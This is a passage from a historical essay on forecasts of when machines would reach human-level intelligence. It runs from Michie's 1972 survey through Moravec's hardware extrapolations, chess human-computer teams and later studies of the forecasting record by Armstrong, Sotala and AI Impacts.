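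| Michie: 32 per cent | 1992 to 2022 | No adult human-level system | Wrong |
| Michie: 42 per cent | After 2022 | People still disagree in 2026 | Right so far |

The largest group gave the latest dates, and its forecast is the only one that has not been wrong. The other 59 per cent of respondents were too optimistic, expecting success by 2022. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly over its thirty years, the median specialist in 1972 expected success in about 2014, some 42 years later. Simon in 1960 and Minsky in 1967 had allowed one generation at most.

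Michie's respondents gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether someone who chose 20 years was nearly certain or only guessing. The survey came after several years of disappointment, and researchers may have been more hopeful in 1960. Still, the survey shows that the bold forecasts were a minority opinion in the field by 1972, when the deadline in Minsky's 1967 forecast was at least twenty years away.

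### Delphi on networked computers

Gordon and Helmer blamed the two months between rounds for some of their trouble. People dropped out, new people joined, and opinions may have changed simply because time had passed. They hoped that better organisation could cut each round to a month, and interactive computing soon offered a much quicker way to run them.

Around 1970 Murray Turoff, who worked on emergency planning for the American government, built a system that let people take part in a Delphi study from computer terminals. Participants could log in at any time, read anonymous proposals and comments, vote, and see how the rest of the group had voted. If a new argument persuaded them, they could change their votes at once instead of waiting for the next questionnaire. People soon used the same methods for general discussion, and Turoff's work became one of the origins of computer conferencing.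 The Institute for the Future, which Helmer had helped to found, developed its own conferencing system on the ARPANET in the early 1970s.

Licklider and Taylor had forecast in 1968 that people would use networks to work on shared models of a problem. A group forecast is a simple model of this kind, so forecasting was among the first kinds of intellectual work that networks changed. The computer collected and displayed opinions while people made the judgements, as Licklider had expected.

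A computer conference also made it easier to record the reasons behind minority opinions, which the 1964 study had failed to do. But if all the participants share a mistaken assumption, immediate feedback may only help them agree on it sooner. No record of forecasts from the period shows that computer conferences produced more accurate forecasts than paper questionnaires. Organisers also had to keep answers to one version of a question separate from answers to a later version. The method was still changing, and Daye (2018) found that its designers tried many versions between 1948 and 1968.

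### Funding cuts and vaguer forecasts

In 1966 a committee chaired by Pierce told American agencies that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and about twice as expensive. It saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific texts. The committee favoured augmentation over automation, and recommended work on tools to help human translators. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

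In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council in a report published in 1973. He thought programs that worked on small problems would fail on large ones because the number of combinations grows too quickly. AI researchers already knew about this growth and used rules of thumb to deal with it, but they had few large successes to show him. After the report, the government ended support for AI at all but two universities.

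American AI research also lost funding when Congress pressed the Pentagon to fund work with a direct military use. But historians disagree about how bad the period was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 boom times. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" in 1974, though a few years later its problems looked much harder. The cuts were severe in British universities and in machine translation research, but not across the whole field.

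The forecasts changed more clearly than the budgets. In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and thought it would take "five to 500 years", or until some time between 1982 and 2477. The latest date was 100 times as far off as the earliest, compared with 2.4 times in Good's 1970 forecast. Such a range is almost impossible to refute and gives a government planner little help. Giving one was still more honest than naming a single date, because nobody knows how long a conceptual breakthrough will take.

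Other researchers mostly stopped giving dates. A later search found only three individual forecasts of human-level machine intelligence published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The search may have missed some, but the low count is consistent with Muehlhauser's finding, from histories of the field, that older researchers had learned to distrust their own forecasts.

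### Expert systems

AI researchers made their field fashionable again around 1980 by promising less. They built expert systems, which contain rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. A simple one for repairing cars might have a rule that if the engine does not turn over and the lights are dim, the battery is probably flat. The program applies its rules to the facts of a case, adds each conclusion to those facts, and continues until it reaches an answer.

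The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called R1 to check that customers' orders included all the right parts. By 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and estimated that they saved it $10 million a year. In eight years the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

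These systems worked because they avoided the problems that Dreyfus had described. R1 worked from a finite list of computer parts and didn't need everyday knowledge to determine whether two parts fit together, so its success wasn't evidence that a program could handle ordinary conversation.

Some promises were larger, such as Japan's 1981 announcement of its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. Muehlhauser still concludes that most of the excitement was about useful products for narrow tasks. The press coverage he quotes supports him, since *Fortune*'s 1982 article opened with talk of genuine machine intelligence but was mostly about how hard simple programs were to write.

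At a 1984 panel, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations might lead to an "AI winter", a collapse of confidence and funding. Minsky and another researcher, Roger Schank, argued that the new systems largely used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. McDermott's warning proved accurate within a few years. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed around 1987, many companies found their expert systems costly to keep up to date, and the Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without producing the machines it had promised.

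### Grudin's account of two rival fields

Jonathan Grudin has worked for decades on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In *AI and HCI* (2009), he argues that his field flourished when AI was out of favour and moved more slowly when AI was popular, because the two competed for money and talented people. AI researchers had ambitious long-term aims and needed expensive machines, while researchers on interaction tried to improve ordinary computers fairly quickly.

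If Grudin is right, mistakenly early dates for machine intelligence caused disappointment and could also have delayed the human-computer collaboration that Licklider predicted. Licklider's case for that collaboration depended on thinking machines being more than a few years away. A funder who believed they were close had less reason to pay for better displays and easier programs, which people would supposedly need only briefly.

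The years after 1987 fit this account best, because companies lost interest in expert systems while graphical screens spread from research laboratories to ordinary offices. The early 1970s fit partly. Military money for basic research became harder to get, and Xerox's new laboratory in Palo Alto hired many of the best people in interactive computing. But Engelbart lost his ARPA funding in the same decade, although he worked on interactive computing, which should have gained by this account.

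The 1960s fit Grudin's account badly, because Licklider's office funded both AI and human-computer interaction. The early 1980s also fit badly, because human-computer interaction grew while expert systems were booming. Its researchers held their first large conference in 1982, and Apple released the Macintosh in 1984. Grudin could reply that the field would have grown even faster without competition from AI, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

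A few rises and falls over thirty years cannot establish a cause, especially when other things were changing. Cheaper processors helped both fields, and cuts in military research could hurt both. Competition was most plausible where one body divided a fixed budget, such as a government agency or a university department choosing whom to hire. Competition explains much less about companies such as Apple and Xerox, which spent their own money on interactive computers they hoped to sell.

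## Forecasts from computing power, and the test case of chess, 1988 to 2017

By the 1980s most AI researchers had stopped naming dates for human-level machine intelligence, but the price of computing was still falling at a fairly steady rate. A few forecasters began to rely on that trend instead of their own impressions of progress. They estimated how much computing the brain does, then extended the trend to find when a given sum would buy that much.

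### From the retina to a date

Hans Moravec made the best-known calculation of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. As Moravec explained in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. In 1988 he scaled this up by the number of nerve cells and got ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain.

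In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec estimated that ordinary computers had about a millionth of the power they needed to match people at seeing and moving. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, the gap would close in 40 years, or by 2031 counting from 1991. Moravec himself forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

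The time needed is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the gap. If the brain does a hundred times more computing than the forecaster thought, the gap grows by only 6.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Years to close a millionfold gap | Years added if the brain estimate is 100 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 7 |
| 18 months | 30 | 10 |
| 2 years | 40 | 13 |
| 4 years | 80 | 27 |

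A hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power therefore moves the forecast from 2028 to about 2041 if the estimate was too low, or to about 2015 if it was too high. This tolerance for error is the method's great attraction, because nobody knew the brain's computing power to within a factor of a hundred. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical of the brain and calculated a figure a hundred times higher from the connections in the cortex. The date depends much more on how fast the price of computing falls. If the price had halved every four years instead of every two, the forecast would have been 2068.

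It also depends on how much someone is willing to spend, as Moravec's own revisions show in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Year of estimate | Brain, in operations a second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 |

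The forecast date moved about 46 years later. At a two-year doubling time, the higher brain estimate adds only 13 years, while the budget cut, at least a millionfold, adds at least 40. The actual shift was smaller than the sum because computing prices had begun to fall faster. Moravec gave up on the billion-dollar project because he saw no sign that anyone would pay for it.

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In 2004 he reported that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second, well before 2010. By 2017 a $699 graphics card could do about 11 trillion, although only on work that divides into many similar calculations. His higher target, set in 1998, is harder to judge. A $1,599 card did about 83 trillion operations a second in 2022, but Moravec also thought a human brain held about 100 trillion bytes,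 about 4,000 times the card's memory.

### Waltz, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (1988), David Waltz estimated that the most powerful computers had about one four-millionth of the brain's power. He worked for Thinking Machines, which built computers with thousands of processors working at once, and he expected the price of such processing to fall tenfold every five years, as the price of memory had. At that rate the gap would close in 33 years, or by about 2021. But Waltz thought hardware would be the easiest part, and he wrote only that AI was possible "perhaps within our lifetimes".

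The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the trend in hardware, but he expected many false starts in software to delay the machines until hardware was well beyond the brain's power. He also reported a 1992 workshop where most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought computers might be ten billion times too weak, a gap that would take 66 years to close if computing power doubled every two years. Vinge kept to his range in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), and it remains open until the end of 2030.

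Vinge also thought that people working very closely with computers might become superhumanly intelligent, and that this would probably be much easier than building a machine from nothing. In his view, Licklider's partnership might itself lead to the event, as well as occupy the period before it.

Ray Kurzweil made the most detailed forecasts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2019 and that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he kept the 2029 date and, according to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, expected the "singularity", a period of change too rapid for people to follow, in about 2045. His 1999 figure for the brain was 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure, but his hardware date was earlier because he assumed that the doubling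 time would keep shrinking. It did not shrink enough, and in 2019 $1,000 bought at most a hundredth of the computing he had forecast.

Kurzweil's predictions for particular years are unusual because outsiders have scored them systematically. Armstrong and colleagues split the 1999 book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers each judged a random selection on a five-point scale from true to false. About 43 per cent of their judgements were "true" or "weakly true", about 43 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Kurzweil had counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong and colleagues considered his accuracy, as scored by the volunteers, surprisingly good and his self-assessment very inaccurate. It is hard to check whether the accuracy was surprisingly good, because nobody asked other informed people in 1999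 to make the same predictions.

Stuart Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. The volunteers in both exercises were self-selected, and many of the predictions were about how people would use technology rather than what it could do. Even so, the drop in accuracy is large enough to suggest that Kurzweil's forecasts were much worse twenty years ahead than ten.

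### Whether ideas follow hardware

John McCarthy, Moravec's former adviser, reviewed the manuscript of *Mind Children* for its publisher. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the extrapolations of computing power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He could accept them and still reject the conclusion because he had long thought that AI lacked ideas rather than computing power.

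Moravec replied to this kind of doubt with a history of the computers AI researchers had used. From 1960 to 1990 a typical one ran at about a million instructions a second, because as prices fell, researchers bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. After 1990 the speed doubled yearly, reaching 500 million instructions a second by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across country. He argued that AI had made little progress for thirty of its first fifty years because its computers had barely become faster, so its record was a poor guide to the next fifty.

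The economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that the examples were badly chosen. Many AI researchers had avoided speech, vision and chess because work in those fields needed fast computers. They had instead picked problems where the obstacle was how much a program knew, and a faster machine might make no difference there. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also concentrated on speed and had achieved little.

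Hanson also asked whether AI would arrive sooner if funders dismissed most researchers and gave supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a computer that costs as much as they do. If computers must become a million times more powerful and their power doubles yearly, AI arrives in year 20. With only ten researchers, each using a $10 million machine, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec did not think ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many depend on luck and so on the number of attempts. Hanson replied that the model left out how many attempts the work needed and how that number varied with staff and machines. If crowding more people into the work had no drawbacks, he argued, funders should stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

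The exchange weakens the claim that hardware alone sets the date, but it also suggests why new ideas might follow faster hardware. A researcher whose program takes a month to run can try twelve versions of an idea in a year, or 12,000 on a machine a thousand times faster. Danny Hillis, who worked with Waltz, wrote in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior* that people can sometimes make something without understanding it. He had simulated evolution to produce efficient programs for sorting numbers, but could not explain in detail how they worked.

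Events since 2012 support Moravec more than his critics. That year, a neural network trained on two graphics cards won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its main methods dated from the 1980s, and the biggest changes since then were in computing power and the supply of labelled pictures. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Large language models then acquired much of the everyday knowledge that Hanson's researchers had expected to write down by hand. Waltz had foreseen that machines would absorb knowledge from digital texts, though he doubted that a machine could learn the organisation of a whole mind.

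The critics were right that suitable hardware is not enough. By 2004 a supercomputer had reached Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody then could program one to hold a conversation. Researchers also needed new designs, including the transformer of 2017, on which large language models depend. Vinge's expectation that software would lag well behind hardware fits this period better than any forecast that assumes machines will match human intellectual work as soon as the hardware is powerful enough.

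Moravec also misjudged who would pay for an expensive computer. He asked why anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of humans were available cheaply, and concluded that AI had to wait for cheap machines. Yet in the same paper he described how a factory could train a program on a supercomputer and copy the result into any number of robots. A company that can sell millions of copies has good reason to buy the expensive machine. Companies later spent hundreds of millions of dollars training single models, so cheap computers mattered much less than he supposed. Computing trends are still useful to forecasters, but a forecast must also account for budgets and the cost of training, which may far exceed the cost of running the finished program.

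### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers that could already solve calculus problems. According to Moravec, the reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. These results, which the Dartmouth group did not have, were evidence for Moravec's paradox, the observation that seeing and moving are harder for computers than reasoning.

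Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain do it extremely well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it. In 1991 he estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

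A forecaster who ranks tasks by how hard people find them will therefore often get the order wrong. The founders of AI made this mistake with theorems and chess, and their forecasts were too early. The same mistake can make a forecast too late, if the forecaster assumes that machines cannot do a task because only highly trained people can.

Moravec's paradox does not reliably predict the order in which machines will match human abilities. Moravec pictured these abilities as a landscape that rising water slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines learned to converse earlier than this picture suggests, probably because people had written so much text that machines could learn from.

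Moravec's forecasts for robots did badly. In 1991 he expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals to arrive between 2000 and 2010, and he thought they would need a computer capable of a billion operations a second. Such computers arrived on time. The best desktop machines had just reached that speed when he wrote *Rise of the Robots*, in which he now expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The robots he forecast in 1991 had not arrived by 2010, which is evidence, from the field he knew best, against his view that computing power was the main limit.

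### How long people stayed useful in chess

Chess is one of the few fields where the length of a period of human-computer collaboration can be measured, because every game has a result. In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would become champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, then beat him in May 1997 with two wins, three draws and one loss.

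Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second with 256 specialised chips. Moravec reports that the rating of the best programs rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, about 46 points a year. Programs would have had to improve about four times as fast to fulfil the ten-year forecast. The rise depended mainly on a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine, and nobody in 1957 knew that so large an increase would be needed. Once the trend was visible, forecasting became easier. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the champion by 2000.

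Moravec also used the match to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 trillion instructions a second to play like Deep Blue, or one-thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the match hardly tests the estimate.

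In June 1998, a year after his defeat, Kasparov tried playing with a computer instead of against one. He and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each using a computer, in a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation. No computer played alone, so the match did not test whether either man and his computer could have beaten one.

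Freestyle tournaments, which began online in 2005, allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first of them with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Hydra, a specialised chess machine in the style of Deep Blue, did poorly. Unaided, the amateurs could not outplay a grandmaster, let alone a good program, but they knew which program to trust in which kind of position and where to make the computers search deeper. Kasparov later argued that a good way of working with the machines had mattered more than strength at chess.

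So people were still improving the best play eight years after a machine had beaten the champion. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2, while human-computer teams were still winning freestyle events. A partnership can continue after the machine becomes better than the person, until the person's corrections no longer improve the machine's moves.

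The evidence for when that happened is thin. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle tournament human-computer teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42. If those 95 games had been coin tosses, the teams would have won at least 53 about 15 per cent of the time, so the margin could easily be luck. The totals also depend on how many entrants of each kind took part. In 2017 a program playing alone reportedly won a similar tournament, with the best human-computer team third. Late that year the company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess entirely by playing itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, with 28 wins and 72 draws.

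None of these tournaments was a controlled experiment. Entrants chose their own programs and hardware, so a team might have won because it had faster computers. Frequent draws also make it hard to tell whether people help. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been drawn, so the results would look the same whether a person added a little or nothing. Counting from 1997, when machines overtook the champion, the period of useful collaboration lasted about twenty years if it ended in 2017, but little more than ten if people stopped helping soon after the last of the early freestyle tournaments in 2008.

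People may stay useful for longer in other fields than they did in chess. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed aim, and a program can quickly play millions of practice games against itself. A medical researcher has to choose which question is worth asking, and may wait years to learn whether a treatment works. Patients and regulators may also insist that a person take responsibility for the decision, even if the computer's advice is better. But the period of collaboration could also be shorter than in chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas improvements to a general system can affect many kinds of work at once, including some in which people have barely begun to use computers as partners.

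## What studies of the forecasting record found, 2012 to 2016

The famous forecasts by Simon, Good, Minsky and Moravec are too few to show whether people are generally bad at predicting when machine intelligence will arrive. To get a larger sample, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala used these predictions in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) to argue that AI experts showed no particular skill at predicting dates. They were probably right, but one of their main pieces of evidence came from a misread spreadsheet.

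### Turning statements into dates

Only 95 of the 257 predictions implied a date for human-level machine intelligence. The others included philosophical claims, such as that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. In *AI timeline predictions*, an early account of the data, Stuart Armstrong noted that people in the first decades of computing were very willing to call AI impossible. Those claims have no date, so the 95 forecasts leave out the most pessimistic opinions of the time.

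Few forecasters gave a year to which they assigned a 50 per cent chance, so Armstrong used a few rules to reduce each statement to a single year.

| What the forecaster gave | Year Armstrong used |
|---|---|
| A range of years | The midpoint, rounded down |
| A year with a 50 per cent chance | That year |
| The opinions of several experts | The median expert's year |
| Only a date for a machine below or above human level | That date, unadjusted |

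The midpoint rule would turn McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years" into 2229, a date he never gave. The rule for groups gives a survey of dozens of people the same weight as one journalist's guess. This rule may also explain why Armstrong found no forecast before the 1990s for a date more than fifty years away, although many specialists in Michie's 1972 survey had made one.

AI Impacts (2015) edited the dataset and interpreted the statements differently. For each statement, its researchers recorded the earliest year by which the forecaster implied that AI was more likely than not, the latest year by which the forecaster implied that it was less likely than not, or both. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives 2080 for the second date but nothing for the first, because the speaker may also doubt that AI will exist by 2090.

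Each method gives misleading dates for some statements. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but the midpoint rule could date their forecasts fifty years apart. AI Impacts avoids that mistake, but if someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, its method gives the year 3000, surely much later than the speaker's real estimate.

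The choice of method changed the median date by at most seven years. The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030, while AI Impacts found a median of 2037 for "more likely than not" and 2033 for "less likely than not". The averages moved further, from 2040 to 2067, because a few extreme dates affect an average much more than a median.

### The comparison of experts with non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala divided the 95 forecasts into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Twenty-one of the expert forecasts (34 per cent) and 13 of the non-expert forecasts (39 per cent) had lead times of 16 to 25 years. The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, which suggested that experts were guessing in the same way as everybody else. Armstrong and colleagues repeated this finding in 2014. They added that the standard deviation of the predicted dates (a measure of their spread around the average) was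 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding dates after 2100.

Two years later Katja Grace of AI Impacts discovered that the two groups did not separate experts from non-experts. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and 62 forecasts were marked "expert authority". This apparently meant either that an expert had given a date without reasons or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An expert who argued from a model or a trend therefore went into the "non-expert" group.

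Moravec, Kurzweil and Good appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while the *Life* journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, but she thought the categories were too muddled to reveal much about expertise.

Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures for four groups. One group was researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level machine intelligence.

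| Group | Lead time of 10 to 25 years | Lead time over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These groups look quite different, but Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The percentages fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, so the 13 per cent for "others" probably represents one forecast. The figures suggest that AGI researchers are more optimistic than other AI researchers, but they can't show which group is right.

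In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post with the same title as Grace's, Sotala (2016) regretted the mistake but argued that the case against expert forecasts still held, because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychologists had good reasons to doubt that anyone could become skilled at such forecasting.

The disagreement among forecasters is the best of these arguments because it sets a minimum for the size of their errors. The typical error of a set of dates, measured as the root mean square, is √(S² + B²), where S is the standard deviation of the dates and B is the distance from their average to the true date. With S at 26 years, the typical error will be 26 years even if the average is exactly right, and about 33 years if the average is 20 years out. Some of the spread comes from forecasters having different machines in mind, which Armstrong did not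 adjust for, but this is unlikely to account for all of it.

This argument applies to individual forecasts. AI Impacts points out that when forecasts differ by a century, many must be wrong, but the group may still be informative. Someone who knew only these forecasts could reasonably conclude that AI was more likely to arrive in the twenty-first century than in the thirtieth.

### Whether AI is always twenty years away

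People often joke that AI is always twenty years away. A cynical explanation is that this is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough off that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the joke. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, and among those for no more than 75 years ahead, 40 per cent were for 15 to 25 years. About twenty years was the most common answer, though nearly two-thirds of all the forecasts were for some other period.

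"Always" also implies that the date recedes as time passes. If forecasters had kept to one date, lead times would have shrunk by a year every year, and the correlation between the year of a forecast and its lead time would have been strongly negative. AI Impacts instead found a correlation of 0.13, so later forecasts looked slightly further ahead. It also found that the median predicted date was 2024 for forecasts made before 2000 and 2042 for those made since. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence about longer trends.

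A forecaster's predicted date for AI can recede even when the reasoning is sound. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has the same chance p of arriving each year. The forecaster's median is 20 years away when (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.5, which makes p about 3.4 per cent. If AI has not arrived after 20 years, the median will again be 20 years away. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed.

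This defence of the receding date becomes weaker the longer the date keeps receding. A forecaster who held that belief in 1950 would have given only a one in eight chance of seeing no AI by 2010. Hardly anyone could be sure that 3.4 per cent was the right figure, and anyone unsure should have lowered it as the years passed without AI, lengthening the lead time. If people did keep saying "twenty years" for six decades, they were probably paying too little attention to the time that had already passed.

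### Forecasters and their own deaths

Another popular explanation is the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict an exciting technology will arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Nobody kept her data, so no one can check her result.

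Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts. In 12 of them (22 per cent), the predicted date fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after it, about nine would have fallen that close. In an earlier count, 6 of 37 forecasts fell within five years. In a tally posted in the discussion of *AI timeline predictions*, which used each person's earliest forecast and assumed that people live to 80, 19 people expected AI within their lifetime and 27 did not.

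AI Impacts tested the law by comparing forecasters' ages with how many years away their predictions were. If the law were true, a 30-year-old would tend to say fifty years and a 70-year-old ten, which would give a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is close to zero.

Maes may still have been right about her own subject, copying a mind into a computer, which might save the forecaster from death. Human-level machine intelligence would not do so directly, so forecasters have less reason to hope that it comes before they die. They may also want AI soon for other reasons, such as money or prestige, which comparing their forecasts with their ages would not reveal.

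### Whether later forecasts resemble the failed ones

By 2012 the dates of 15 forecasts had passed without human-level machine intelligence. Most of these forecasts were made before the AI winter of the late 1980s. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the lead times of these forecasts and saw an "uncanny similarity" to those of the other forecasts. They inferred that recent forecasters were quite likely to be making the same errors as the forecasters already proved wrong.

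AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference. A forecast can fail only after its date has passed, so forecasts with short lead times are overrepresented among the failures, regardless of the forecasters' skill. A forecast made in 2000 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012, even if it was absurd.

Suppose, for example, that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people expect AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that AI still does not exist at the end of 2010.

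| Year of forecast | "In 10 years" | "In 20 years" | "In 30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Open |
| 2000 | Failed | Open | Open |

In this example, half of the failed forecasts had a lead time of 10 years, compared with a third of all the forecasts. The failed forecasts look more optimistic than the rest even though forecasters' habits did not change between 1980 and 2000. Armstrong and Sotala thought that the lead times of the failed forecasts in the real data matched those of the whole set. If that is right, later forecasters must have given fewer long lead times than earlier ones. The similarity is therefore evidence that forecasting changed, but not strong evidence, because 15 forecasts are too few to show that two distributions match.

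A fairer test compares all the early forecasts with all the late ones, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts did this, using the year 2000 as the dividing line. The share of forecasters who expected AI within a given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance. So recent forecasters gave lead times much like those of their predecessors. If the earlier forecasters had poor methods, this similarity is some reason to doubt the later ones, as Armstrong and Sotala suspected, but different reasoning can lead to similar answers.

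All six forecasts from before 1980 had lead times shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. This calculation probably overstates how unusual they were, because the early forecasters influenced one another and Good made several forecasts. Michie's 1972 survey was less optimistic than the six public forecasts, and no more optimistic than most surveys since 2005.

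### Who made the forecasts

Muehlhauser traced the sources of 65 individual forecasts in the AI Impacts version. He knew the collection well because he had helped commission the original search, as Armstrong acknowledged in *AI timeline prediction data*. Muehlhauser concluded that about 70 per cent of the forecasts came from three narrow groups. The first AI scientists made five of them before 1971, and a close circle of futurists who had met through mailing lists in the 1990s made 18. Another 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

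He put 29 forecasts in a category for the rest, but the four numbers add up to 75, not 65. The three named groups total 46, which is 71 per cent of 65 but only 61 per cent of 75. He gave their share as about 70 per cent, so the 29 is most likely a mistake for 19.

Kruel's interviewees were fairly varied and included a leading mathematician, a historian and a future co-founder of DeepMind. But he asked them nearly the same questions within about a year, so their answers are closer to a small survey than to 23 separately published forecasts. The futurists of the 1990s read and argued with one another, and one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded the institute that paid for the search. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. He found several forecasts in his own reading that were missing from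 the collection.

People who expect AI soon also have more reason to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons, including that an event ten years away worries readers more than one a century away. The way researchers collect forecasts can add to this bias toward early dates. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original dataset included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a forecast but not Kapor's. It also contained several forecasts of 70 years from a group that had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The researchers had kept only the "within 70 years" answers.

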